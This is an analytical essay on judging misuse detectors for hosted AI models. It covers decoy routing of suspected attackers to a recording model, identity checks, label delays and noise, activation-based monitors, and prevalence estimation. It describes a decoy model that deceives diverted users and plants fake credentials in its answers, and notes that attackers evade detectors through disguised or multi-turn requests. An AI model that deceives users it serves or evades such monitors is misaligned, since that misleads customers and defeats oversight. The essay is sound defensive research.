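Planted keys expose only people who look for keys. *HoneyRoute* (Jin, 2026) proposes drawing out other suspects on a hosted service by sending their requests to a decoy model that records the conversation. A small language model converts each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Seven small classifiers then use those numbers to score the request for different kinds of attack, such as jailbreaks or malicious code. If any score passes its threshold, the decoy answers instead of the real model. This check adds about 38 milliseconds.

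Jin tested two types of decoy. One is a similar model that answers normally while the operator records everything. The other plants bait, such as a fake credential, in its answers. On a test set of 61 malicious and 42 harmless requests, the system caught 56 of the malicious ones (91.8%) and diverted six of the harmless ones, so 90.3% of the requests it flagged were malicious.

The system was much worse at handling honest security work. It initially diverted nine of 30 questions that defenders asked, such as how to strengthen a firewall for web applications. After Jin trained an extra classifier on 37 similar questions, it diverted one in 30. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could still be as high as about 17%.

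Jin also tested whether the system could detect an attack spread over several messages. The first test used 44 conversations written by a language model, 14 of them attacks. Diverting a conversation after any one high-scoring message caught every attack but also flagged 73% of the harmless conversations. A rule based on rising scores worked better. In a later test on held-out conversations, a combined rule caught all 35 attacks and flagged two of the 25 harmless ones.

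These results are hard to apply to real traffic because models from one family wrote both the attacks and the harmless conversations. The steady rise in scores may reflect how those models pace an attack. Jin also used some material from other sources, including harmless requests from a production service, published jailbreaks and four human-written attack scripts from PyRIT. All four scripts triggered the system at the first message, so they did not test the rule for rising scores.

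More importantly, Jin reports no experiment in which real attackers talked to the decoy. Jin tested whether attackers would notice the switch by having another model compare the decoy's answers to harmless requests with the real model's. It rated 93% of the answers from the decoy without bait as equivalent. That is an encouraging sign of the decoy's quality, but an attacker might compare answers more carefully or ask for something only the real model can do. The study also can't show whether diverted attackers reveal more about their purpose, which would be the main reason to divert them instead of refusing.

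The recordings would be of limited use for linking accounts. When Jin disguised requests from 30 artificial campaigns, the best method matched a request to the right campaign 57% of the time, compared with 3% by chance. But when a simpler version was used to identify pairs of requests from the same campaign, nine in ten of the links it proposed were wrong. An investigator could use the campaign matches to decide where to look, but should not suspend anybody because of a proposed link between two requests.

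Diversion also deceives the honest customers it catches, a problem that hrbrmstr's decoys didn't have because they served no customers. According to Jin's ethics statement, the system changes nothing visible to benign users, yet it diverted seven of 100 harmless requests in a stress test. Customers who sent such requests would get answers from a different model than the one they were paying for. The version with selective bait would have added a fake credential to its answers to 39% of a sample of harmless requests if the system had diverted them. A developer who copied that credential into a program and ran it would set off an alert, so using a key that the model supplied unasked is weaker evidence of hostile purpose than using one taken from a hidden file.

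### Asking for verification

A hosted service can also respond openly, by asking a flagged customer for proof of identity before continuing. Whether the customer leaves is evidence, because a person with a false identity has more reason to leave. But some honest people also leave because they don't want to hand over a passport or would rather switch to a competitor than wait.

Suppose a detector flags 1,000 accounts, 900 of which belong to honest users. The provider asks all 1,000 for identification, and 60% of the honest users and 10% of the hostile ones pass (both rates are invented).

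| Outcome | Honest accounts | Hostile accounts | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Pass the check | 540 | 10 | 1.8% |
| Leave | 360 | 90 | 20% |

Passing is reassuring, but leaving is only weak evidence that an account is hostile. Leaving doubles the probability of hostility, but four in five people who leave are honest, so a provider that treated everyone who left as an attacker would report 360 innocent people.

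Checking the target would give better evidence of permission than checking the person. The provider could ask the sender to place a short code on the server under test, much as companies that issue website certificates ask applicants to prove they control a domain. A tester could ask the client to place the code, but someone planning a first break-in would have no way to get it there. An intruder who already controlled the server could still pass. The method would not work for software that isn't running anywhere yet.

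Asking a question, such as who owns the system, inconveniences honest users much less. The answer is as easy to fake as any other claim of permission, but it can still be useful if a later request contradicts it, as when a sender says that a server belongs to their employer and then asks how to sell its customer records.

### How responses change the log

Every reply changes what the sender does next, so traffic recorded after a reply isn't comparable with traffic recorded before it. Soro and colleagues measured the effect over two months in 2021, using groups of eight addresses. In the first month, addresses that completed connections received three times as much traffic as silent ones. Those that imitated common services on their usual ports received seven times as much, and those that imitated services on any port received more than 400 times as much.

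That last group of addresses attracted only about 20% more senders than the silent ones over the two months. Ten senders accounted for 95% of its traffic, mostly by guessing remote-desktop passwords. Anyone who measured adversarial pressure by counting connections would have reported an enormous rise, but most of the increase came from a few persistent programs responding to the decoys.

The same can happen with far less traffic. Egloff and colleagues compared two equally large blocks of IPv6 addresses over 12 weeks. The silent block received 43 packets and the responsive block received 3,416, but a single campaign caused the responsive block's peak in traffic.

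Replying to senders also affects traffic to nearby addresses that never reply. In Soro and colleagues' experiment, silent addresses near the active decoys attracted about 12% more senders than silent addresses in a separate block. Two weeks after the researchers switched the decoys off, traffic to the decoys' addresses was still above normal. An operator who used neighbouring addresses as a comparison group, or measured a new baseline the day after an experiment, would therefore misjudge the effect of replying.

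On a hosted service, an operator's response can make hostile traffic seem to disappear. In Jin's stress test, which consisted mostly of attacks, diversion cut the real model's token use by 97.8%. An analyst who saw only that model's log would have concluded that the attacks had almost stopped, although they were continuing.

Verification can have a similar effect. In the example above, the number of hostile accounts in the flagged group falls from 100 to 10. If 60 of the 90 people who left return under new names and word their requests so that the detector misses them, 70 are still active. The log would show a 90% drop, although the number of active hostile users had fallen by only 30%.

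Attackers may also learn from the response. In the canary case, Amazon's refusal messages included the name of the blocking rule, which ended in "DenyAll". A thief who read the message could recognise the next credential with the same rule after one attempt. An operator who reused the rule would then record less activity per theft, even if the thieves' intentions had not changed.

A provider could measure some of these effects by choosing at random which flagged accounts must verify themselves, then following both groups and any new accounts linked to them. It would need to put linked accounts in the same group, since an operator with accounts in both could move work from one to the other. The experiment would be acceptable only for low-risk requests, because the accounts that didn't have to verify would keep getting full answers.

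## How well can a misuse detector be judged without true labels?

To count the hostile sessions a detector misses, a provider needs a list of all hostile sessions, and a provider with that list would have little need for the detector. Lee's simulation supplies such a list, so Lee could grade one detector against the true labels and then against the labels a real safety team would have.

### Three labels for every session

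The simulation runs day by day. For each hostile campaign, it draws a type, an operator and a level of skill, then creates the accounts. A campaign to copy the model averages about 12 accounts. They behave like casual users at first, then probe the model and extract answers for about a month. The campaign ends when it has covered 80% of its subject matter or the provider has suspended 70% of its accounts. Skilled operators respond to suspensions by giving the remaining accounts more work.

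Every session has three labels:

- The truth, which the simulation fixes when it creates the session.
- The analysts' verdict, which is reliable but typically arrives 14 to 90 days later, and never arrives for most hostile sessions.
- The operational label, such as a suspension, which is also late and can be wrong in either direction.

Lee trained the detector on operational labels, since a real team has few other kinds. The detector combines many small decision trees and uses features of the session plus the account's activity over the previous seven days. No account appeared in both the training and the test data, so the detector could not do well just by recognising accounts.

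### One detector, three scores

The detector scores each session and flags those that reach a threshold the operator chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more hostile sessions, so recall rises, but precision usually falls because more harmless sessions get flagged. The area under the precision-recall curve averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector has an area of 1, and one that guesses at random has an area about equal to the prevalence, which is 0.03 here.

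| Labels used for grading | Sessions labelled hostile | Area under the curve | Recall at 1% false alarms | Precision at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 3.22% | 0.993 | 99.3% | 76.7% |
| Analysts' verdicts | 0.70% | 0.609 | 80.1% | 36.0% |
| Operational labels | 1.47% | 0.313 | 37.9% | 36.0% |

The detector and its scores are the same in every row. Of the 100,000 test sessions, 3,220 are hostile, but analysts confirm only 700. A flawless detector that flagged exactly those 3,220 would have a precision of 22% against the analysts' verdicts, because the other 2,520 correct flags would count as mistakes. The area of 0.609 is much higher than 22%, probably because the detector gives its highest scores to the conspicuous attacks that analysts confirm most often. A detector that was better at finding inconspicuous attacks could therefore be rated worse.

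Operational labels also accuse harmless customers, and another of Lee's measures gives a rough idea of how often. It is the chance that a random session labelled hostile outscores a random session labelled harmless (the area under the ROC curve). Against operational labels it is 0.842. Correctly labelled hostile sessions should win about 99% of these comparisons. Wrongly accused customers should win about half, if they look like other harmless customers. If q is the share of hostile labels that are wrong, then

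0.99(1 − q) + 0.5q ≈ 0.842,

which gives a q of about 0.3. By this estimate, only about 1,000 of the 3,220 hostile sessions have a hostile operational label.

This measure can look reassuring when hostile sessions are rare. It is 0.994 against the analysts' verdicts, but the area under the precision-recall curve is 0.609. *robROSE* (2020), a paper on fraud detection, recommends the precision-recall area for such imbalanced data.

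Lee concludes that the detector is more accurate than the labels used to grade it. That is right for the simulation, but a real provider that measured 0.313 could not tell whether it had an excellent detector and bad labels or a mediocre detector and good labels. *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Tittelfitz, 2023) showed that using the detector to correct the labels makes its error rates look lower than they are, even if the correction makes few mistakes overall. When the detector is confidently wrong about an honest customer, the correction relabels that customer as hostile, and the false alarm is no longer counted.

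Bad labels can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose 100 accounts are hostile and the detector flags 40 of them. Investigators confirm all 40, and outside tips lead them to five more. Measured recall is 40 out of 45, or 89%, while true recall is 40%. Lee's simulation leaves this effect out because it produced all its labels before the detector existed. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) describes how estimates become biased when the choice of cases to check depends on the detector's decision or on the true label.

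### Why recent sessions look harmless

For copying campaigns, Lee assumed that the provider eventually labels only 10% of sessions, with a median delay of about 90 days. The delays follow a log-normal distribution, so some labels arrive much later. The table shows what this implies for a session of a given age, ignoring labels that spread from other sessions on the same account.

| Days since the session | Copying sessions labelled by then |
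|---|---|
| 30 | 0.14% |
| 60 | 2.1% |
| 90 | 5% |
| 180 | 9.2% |
| No limit | 10% |

If there were 10,000 copying sessions every month, a report on the month just ended would include fewer than 14 of them. Six months later, the count for that month would have passed 900. A chart of confirmed copying would therefore always fall towards the present, even if the amount of copying stayed the same. Lee discarded everything after day 320 so that unconfirmed copying sessions would not train the detector to treat recent attacks as harmless.

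Delay also distorts the mix of confirmed attacks. In the simulation, the provider recognises attempts to overload the service in under a day, so last week's confirmed attacks would be mostly overload attempts, however much copying was going on.

Waiting for labels solves more of the problem in card fraud than in AI misuse. Fraudulent payments come to light quickly, while genuine ones mostly count as confirmed after a fixed period, according to *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024). A cardholder has a reason to complain, so silence is good evidence that a payment was genuine. The owner of a stolen API key may complain about the bill, but nobody outside the provider is likely to notice someone copying its model. In Lee's simulation, nine in ten copying sessions stay unlabelled however long the provider waits.

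The 90-day delay may be too pessimistic for large campaigns. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. More recently, it has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to copying, some less than two hours after they started, according to a Chinese news report by 许, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. But the two-hour figure covers only the fastest cases Anthropic caught, so it can't be used to estimate the median delay, and the delay for undetected campaigns can't be measured.

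### When one mistake labels a whole account

An analyst who decides that an account is malicious will usually distrust everything it has done. Lee therefore made one random draw per account to decide whether its labels were wrong, and applied the result to all its sessions. This makes errors cluster by account instead of occurring independently. If a provider wrongly suspends a business with 2,000 sessions, that one decision creates 2,000 false labels. A test set with 500 hostile sessions from ten accounts reflects only ten decisions, so its results are much less certain than they would be with 500 independently labeled sessions.

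Lee's rules for relabelling an account's past depend on the attack. Once the provider confirms a copying account, all its sessions are labelled hostile, including the early ones in which it imitated a casual user. Other users, such as jailbreakers, might have started out as curious researchers, so their sessions from before the suspension or the late verdict keep their harmless labels. Otherwise the detector would learn from knowledge that nobody had at the time.

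A stolen key would need yet another rule, because relabelling the account's whole history would label the real owner's work as attacks. The provider would have to work out when the thief took over.

Acting on whole accounts also multiplies false alarms. Lee's typical heavy user has about five sessions a day, or 150 a month. If each session had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, 78% of such users would be falsely flagged at least once in a month. In practice, false flags probably cluster on a few unusual customers, so fewer people would be affected, but they would be flagged repeatedly.

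### A copying account and a heavy user

Copying is slow to confirm, partly because it looks like enthusiastic use. Lee's settings for copying accounts and enthusiastic accounts overlap on about half of the listed features.

| Feature | Copying account | Heavy legitimate user |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions a day | about 4 | about 5 |
| Requests per session | about 33 | about 25 |
| Danger score of the text | 0.03 | 0.04 |
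| Share of use through the API | 95% | 25% |
| Typical variation in the gap between requests | 8 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Variation in how predictable the wording is | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| New subject matter covered | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The last four rows separate the accounts well in the simulation. They would be less useful for telling a copier from an honest company whose software sends thousands of documents through one template, because that company would also use the API, keep a steady rhythm and repeat its wording. Only the range of subjects might distinguish the two. But a customer who tests a model from ten accounts would also cover many subjects, and *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) notes that such a customer looks like a copier.

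Real accounts can also mix benign and hostile use, whereas each of Lee's hostile accounts has one fixed purpose. Anthropic described a proxy network of more than 20,000 accounts that carried copying traffic alongside unrelated customers' requests. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that tests of copying detectors commonly use accounts that are either wholly innocent or wholly hostile. These tests therefore leave out the harder case of mixed accounts.

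### Separate thresholds for each attack

Besides flagging sessions, Lee's detector estimates the probability of each of eight kinds of attack, so that the case can go to the right team. Choosing the most probable of the nine classes, including "harmless", would leave suspicious sessions unreported. About 97% of sessions are harmless, so "harmless" is nearly always the most probable class. For example, the rule would not report a session with a 40% chance of being a copying attempt and a 60% chance of being harmless.

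The best of Lee's alternatives calls a session harmless only if it is at least 95% likely to be harmless. Otherwise, it divides the probability of each attack by a threshold set for that attack and picks the attack with the highest ratio. Suppose a session is 90% likely to be harmless, 6% likely to be copying and 4% likely to be a jailbreak, with invented thresholds of 2% for copying and 4% for jailbreaks. The ratio is 3 for copying and 1 for a jailbreak, so the session goes to the team that handles copying.

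Lee graded the rules by macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is low if either is low, and macro-F1 is its plain average over the nine classes, so a rare attack counts as much as harmless use. The new rule raised macro-F1 from 0.295 to 0.489. Most of the gain came from two attacks that the detector had ranked well but almost never chose:

| Class | F1, most probable class | F1, separate thresholds |
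|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 0.006 | 0.830 |
| Copying | 0.000 | 0.653 |
| Harmful use, such as malware | 0.040 | 0.466 |
| Overloading the service | 0.616 | 0.513 |
| Stolen keys | 0.451 | 0.337 |
| Misuse of agents | 0.000 | 0.042 |

Misuse of agents, the kind of attack in Anthropic's 2025 espionage case, remained almost impossible to identify by type. The detector may still flag such a session as hostile but would send it to the wrong team.

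Lee tuned the thresholds on operational labels but compared the finished rules using true labels. A real provider with only operational labels would have to choose among the rules by a less reliable score, and might not pick the best one.

### How much depends on the simulation

Lee set the parameters by hand from published estimates and general knowledge, and describes them as illustrative, so the 3.22% figure isn't evidence about any real provider's traffic. The near-perfect score of 0.993 is also suspect, because the detector relied heavily on signals that Lee had built into the simulation, such as request volume, the range of subjects and shared devices. Lee acknowledges that real traffic is likely to be harder and doesn't determine how circular the result is.

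The simulation also has no authorised testers, who attack systems with permission. Its harmless accounts belong to casual users, heavy users, developers, businesses and researchers. In 100,000 sessions, 3,220 of them hostile, the detector flags 3,197 hostile sessions and 968 harmless ones at a 1% false-alarm rate. Suppose 1,000 of the harmless sessions came from testers whose work looked exactly like an attack. The detector would then flag 993 of those as well, which would lower its precision from 77% to 62%, and more training on the same features would not help it tell testers from attackers.

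The argument about labels is more reliable than the numbers. Missing verdicts will make correct flags look like mistakes in any log, whatever the true prevalence of misuse. Each provider would have to measure on its own traffic how large this effect is and whether other errors outweigh it.

### Detectors trained on testers' attacks

Attacks by testers are an attractive source of training data because the provider knows who sent them, but a detector may learn what testers do instead of what attackers do. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on this. It describes a small detector for Reflection AI's model Beam that uses the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text. The data combined conversations from deployment, examples bought from vendors and attacks by an automated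 tester, a program that tries one approach after another on a model.

With a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless conversations, the detector caught 92.1% of the harmful conversations from the automated tester but only 72.7% of those from deployment. With a looser threshold meant to flag 5%, it caught 97.8% and 92.5%.

Alfano and colleagues also trained a version only on the automated tester's conversations. They scored it from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), counting only thresholds that flag at most a tenth of harmless passages. It scored 0.937 on new conversations from the same tester and 0.698 on the deployment and vendor data. Training on a mixture of all the sources raised the deployment and vendor score to 0.836 and lowered the score on the tester's conversations by only 0.007.

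The tester's forceful style was probably not the main reason for the gap, because detectors trained on plain requests did almost as well on adversarial ones, and vice versa. Something else about the deployment data must have been unfamiliar to the detectors, perhaps the tasks or the way people describe them.

If known attacks come mostly from testers, measured recall will mostly reflect how well the detector catches testers. A provider might have 1,000 confirmed hostile sessions, 900 from testers and 100 from real attackers. If the detector caught 92.1% of the testers' sessions and 72.7% of the real attackers', overall recall would be 90%, even though it missed more than a quarter of the real attacks. Reporting recall separately for each group would show this gap. Labelling the testers' sessions harmless would be worse than combining the groups, because the detector would learn to ignore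 the same requests from real attackers.

Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses random real traffic as harmless examples and constructed attacks as hostile ones. This is practical, but any real attack in the random traffic counts as harmless, and a detector could score well partly by telling constructed text from real text. The test traffic came from a different Google product than the training traffic, which made the test harder.

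A detector can miss most attacks of a new kind without its alerts showing any problem. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) describes a network intrusion detector tested on a day of attacks unlike those in its training data. Its precision was 98.7% but its recall was 2.4%, so it missed about 247,000 of 253,000 attacks. Someone who reviewed only its alerts would have found nearly all of them correct and seen none of the missed attacks.

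False-alarm rates also change with the traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold set on curated harmless prompts may flag a very different share of real users. In Alfano and colleagues' tests, the threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless conversations flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions but about 19% of the harmless conversations from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models by attacking them. The Gray Swan sample was small, but the result suggests that people who do security work may be falsely flagged far more often than other customers.

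A language model assigned the labels behind these results by applying a written policy, so the labels can be wrong too. The researchers read passages that the detector had flagged but the labels marked as harmless, and many did seem harmful. They left the labels and scores unchanged. This was wise because reading only flagged passages can reveal label errors whose correction would raise the detector's score, but not harm that both the detector and the labels missed.

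### When is a suspicion strong enough to act on?

Even with a good detector, a provider has to decide how probable hostility must be before it acts. Let p be the probability that an account is hostile, C_FP the cost of acting against an honest user (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of leaving a hostile one alone (a false negative). Correct decisions cost nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

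(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the principle of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost. If a wrongful suspension costs 1 unit and a missed attacker costs 20, the threshold for suspending an account is a 1/21 probability that it is hostile, or about 4.8%. Among 21 accounts exactly at the threshold, one is hostile and 20 are honest. Suspending them all costs 20 units, and so does leaving them all alone.

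The rule can therefore recommend suspending people who are almost certainly innocent. That is a reason to choose milder responses where possible and to count the harm to honest users in full. The threshold depends on the response, as these invented costs show:

| Response | Cost to an honest user | Harm prevented if hostile | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for identification | 0.1 | 10 | 1% |
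| Suspend for a week | 1 | 20 | 4.8% |
| Close a business account for good | 10 | 20 | 33% |

Missing a ransomware gang matters more than missing a spammer, which is another reason for separate thresholds. Correct refusals can also lose a provider money. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by refusing traffic from copiers, who pay for what they use. A provider that counted this loss would set a higher threshold.

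The rule also needs the true probability that a session is hostile, but a detector trained on operational labels estimates the probability that the session will be labelled hostile. Suppose a session has a 40% chance of being part of a copying campaign, and the provider labels only 10% of campaign sessions as hostile. Even a detector that had learned the labels perfectly would give the session a score of 4%. That is below the rule's 4.8% threshold, so the provider would take no action, with an expected loss of 8 units compared with 0.6 for suspending the account.

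*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes an alternative, which is to try many thresholds on past data and keep the one with the lowest total loss. With operational labels this has the same flaw, because uncaught attackers add nothing to the recorded loss from doing nothing, so the threshold comes out too high. Dividing the 4% by the 10% labelling rate would give the right answer. Lee could do that because the rate was a setting in the simulation, but a real provider would have to estimate it, for instance by having analysts investigate a random sample of accounts that no detector had flagged.

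## How much of the traffic is hostile?

Nobody outside the AI companies knows what share of their traffic is hostile. For the simulation, Lee assumed that between 0.01% and 5% of requests to a given provider are hostile, a 500-fold range. A provider can estimate the share more accurately from its own logs, but it can't just count the sessions its detector flags, because some flags are false alarms, others are for people who had permission, and the detector misses some attacks.

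A hypothetical provider handles 10 million sessions in a month, and its detector flags 150,000 of them (1.5%). An attack session here means one whose requests amount to an attack or other misuse, whoever sent them. In tests, the detector flagged 80% of attack sessions (a recall of 0.80) and left 99% of harmless sessions unflagged (a specificity of 0.99).

### Correcting for false alarms

If p is the true share of attack sessions, the detector's correct flags make up recall × p of all sessions, and its false alarms make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − p). Adding the two gives

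flagged share = recall × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it the same way. In the example, p is 0.005 / 0.79, or about 0.63%, which means about 63,000 attack sessions. The detector catches about 51,000 of them. The other 99,000 flags are false alarms, so only about a third of the flags are correct.

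Most flags are wrong because attacks are rare, as with warning signs borrowed from decoys. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. If the software flagged all 20 and raised one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At one false alarm per 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms. Missing some of the intrusion records matters much less. If the software flagged only 70% of them at the lower false-alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real.

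The corrected estimate is just as sensitive to false alarms:

| Specificity | False alarms | Estimated attack sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 10,000 | 175,000 |
| 0.995 | 49,000 | 126,000 |
| 0.99 | 99,000 | 63,000 |
| 0.985 | 150,000 | 0 |
| 0.98 | more than the number of flags | below zero |

At a specificity of 0.985, false alarms would account for all 150,000 flags. At 0.98, the estimated number of attack sessions is negative, so that specificity can't be right for this traffic. The estimate is less sensitive to recall. A recall of 0.9 would give 56,000 attack sessions, and 0.6 would give 85,000.

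*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the same correction in a study of peer reviews and replaces negative values with zero. This is reasonable, but a provider that does the same should tell its readers, who could otherwise mistake the zero for evidence that there were no attacks.

The correction matters much less when the thing being counted is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a detector with 82.5% recall and 94.2% specificity to look for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents. It found flaws in 26.1% of the add-ons, and the correction raised this only to 26.5%. A detector with the same specificity would raise about 580,000 false alarms on the example's traffic even if nobody attacked.

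Pinterest, the image-sharing site, estimates what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. It normally reports the uncorrected figure, but corrects it once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). In the example, the false-alarm rate is 1% and the measured share is 1.5%, so by this rule the provider has to correct.

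### How precise is the corrected figure?

With 10 million sessions, chance variation in the number of flags adds an error of only about 950 sessions either way, if sessions are independent. The main difficulty is measuring specificity. Suppose the provider checked 1,000 harmless sessions and found that the detector had flagged ten. The 95% confidence interval for specificity would run from 98.2% to 99.5%, so the number of attack sessions could be anywhere from zero to about 128,000. To get within 10% of the true number, the provider would have to check about 150,000 harmless sessions.

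Edwards and colleagues give a real example from East Africa. Of 225 pregnant people who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error is so large mostly because the study that measured the test's specificity included only 32 people without HIV.

How the interval is calculated matters too. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's interval performs poorly because it assumes that errors follow a symmetrical bell curve. In the example, that interval would run from about −14,000 to 141,000 sessions. A better approach is to redraw the test results at random thousands of times, recalculate the estimate each time and report the middle 95% of the estimates.

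Recall and specificity also have to be valid for the traffic in question. A specificity measured on ordinary coding sessions would be too high for a product that security workers use, because Alfano and colleagues' detector flagged security workers far more often. Both rates also have to use the same unit as the estimate. If the detector flags at least one session from 95% of hostile accounts, a provider might put 0.95 into the formula and get 53,000 attack sessions instead of 63,000. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines an AI judge that checks other AI systems' conversations with customers, reports a mismatch of this kind in its own correction. In one batch, the judge flagged nothing. Because its recall was only about 0.2, that is almost no evidence that nothing was wrong, and no formula can recover the true number from zero flags.

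When true cases are rare, one remedy is to apply the correction only to a subset where they are common. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy. It warns that if only about one report in a thousand is a true case, the corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is nearly perfect. The study therefore applied the correction only to reports selected by a first filter, 78% of which were true cases. An AI provider could do the same with a first filter that takes little compute, but the count would leave out every attack the filter missed.

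### Adding the sender's purpose

The estimate of 63,000 still includes authorised testers, because their sessions contain real attacks. To separate them, the provider picks 500 of the 150,000 flags at random, and reviewers investigate each one, including the account's history and, where possible, the customer's explanation.

| Verdict | Of the 500 flags | Scaled up to all 150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 40 | 12,000 |
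| Authorised tester | 60 | 18,000 |
| Unknown intent | 70 | 21,000 |
| Harmless | 330 | 99,000 |

The 330 harmless sessions are almost exactly what the corrected estimate predicts, so the assumed specificity looks about right.

The flagged sessions would include 12,000 hostile ones if none of the unknown-intent sessions were hostile, and 33,000 if all of them were. The detector misses a fifth of attack sessions, so the provider divides both numbers by 0.8 and gets 15,000 to 41,250 hostile sessions, or 0.15% to 0.41% of its traffic.

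The provider should report the range rather than a single number, because the unsolved cases may be quite different from the solved ones. Dividing the 70 unknown cases in the same ratio as the solved ones, 40 hostile to 60 authorised, would give 25,500 hostile sessions. A hired tester can usually produce a contract when asked, which suggests that more of the unknown senders are hostile, but students and independent researchers have no contract to produce. The provider can't tell which effect is larger.

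Chance also affects which 500 flags the reviewers receive, and allowing for this sampling error widens the range to about 11,000 to 48,000. A larger audit would reduce the sampling error, but only better evidence about the senders can resolve the 70 unknown cases.

The weakest assumption is that the detector catches 80% of hostile sessions. Providers may measure recall largely on testers' attacks, and Alfano and colleagues' detector caught a smaller share of harmful conversations from deployment than of testers' attacks. If hostile senders disguise their work well enough to cut recall to 40%, both ends of the range double, to 30,000 and 82,500. The audit of 500 flags could not reveal this problem, because it includes none of the attacks that the detector missed.

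### Auditing what the detector left alone

To estimate how many hostile sessions the detector misses, reviewers have to read a random sample of the 9.85 million sessions it did not flag. Counting only senders whose hostility reviewers could confirm, the detector misses 3,000 hostile sessions if its recall is 0.8 and 18,000 if it is 0.4. In a sample of 10,000 unflagged sessions, reviewers would find about 3 hostile sessions in the first case and about 18 in the second. A sample of that size is large enough to tell the two cases apart, but too small to measure the number of missed sessions precisely.

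If q is the hostile share of the unflagged sessions and d is the acceptable error as a fraction of q, the number of sessions to read is roughly

n = 1.96² × (1 − q) / (q × d²).

The sample grows quickly as hostile sessions become rarer:

| Aim | Sample if 3,000 are hostile | Sample if 18,000 are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of finding at least one | 9,800 | 1,600 |
| Estimate within 50% of the true number | 50,000 | 8,400 |
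| Estimate within 20% of the true number | 315,000 | 52,000 |

At ten minutes a session, the largest of these audits would take more than 50,000 hours. Lee makes a similar point about collecting training data. If one request in 10,000 is hostile, finding 1,000 hostile examples means searching ten million requests.

A small audit that finds no hostile sessions is only weak evidence that they are rare. If reviewers find none in n sessions, the true share could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit of a 95% interval). As many as 59,000 of the unflagged sessions could be hostile after a clean audit of 500, and about 3,000 after a clean audit of 10,000.

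Reviewers can find more hostile sessions by reading a larger share of the suspicious ones, as long as they correct for this when they estimate the total. Suppose 100,000 unflagged sessions scored just below the detector's threshold and contain 2,000 of the 3,000 hostile sessions it missed. Reviewers read 5,000 of these and 5,000 of the other 9.75 million unflagged sessions. Each hostile session they find in the first group counts as 20, and each one in the second counts as 1,950. This gives the right total on average, but reviewers would most likely find either no hostile sessions in the second group, which gives an estimate of about 2,000, or one, which gives about 3,950.

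Dobi and colleagues use this method every day. Adding a risk score produced 6 to 11 times as many rule-breaking items in the sample as choosing items only by how many people viewed them. In their simulation, a moderate preference for risky items narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but an extreme preference produced an interval 2.9 times as wide as the moderate preference did. Every item also needs some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for a group that reviewers never sample.

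Pinterest can label daily samples of 10,000 to 100,000 items because a language model does most of the labelling. An AI provider could do this too, but it would have to correct for the model's own false alarms. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when one item in 1,000 breaks the rules, a labeller that wrongly flags one harmless item in 1,000 will be wrong in about half of its positive verdicts. As few as one in 3,300 of the example's unflagged sessions is hostile, and at that rate more than three-quarters of the labeller's positive verdicts would be wrong. People would therefore have to check every session the model labelled hostile.

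Even a large audit has gaps, because reviewers can't read sessions whose text the provider doesn't keep, and a session disguised well enough to fool the detector may also fool the reviewers.

### Using only the confirmed cases

A provider that can't afford large audits still has its confirmed hostile sessions. The rest of its log mixes harmless sessions with hostile ones that nobody has confirmed. Machine-learning researchers call this problem learning from positive and unlabelled data. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys the methods for it. Most of these methods assume that the labelled cases are "selected completely at random", meaning that every hostile session has the same chance, c, of being labelled.

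If that is true, the number of hostile sessions is the number of labelled ones divided by c. Suppose the provider has confirmed 6,600 hostile sessions. If those are 60% of all hostile sessions, there were 11,000, and if they are 22%, there were 30,000. The log alone can't show which is right because, as Bekker and Davis explain, labels can be scarce either because hostile sessions are rare or because the provider seldom labels them.

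The provider therefore needs outside evidence about c, the share of hostile sessions it confirms. For example, the police might seize a criminal's server and find records of the sessions it ran. If the provider had already confirmed 60% of those sessions as hostile, it could take c to be 0.6 and estimate 11,000 hostile sessions in total.

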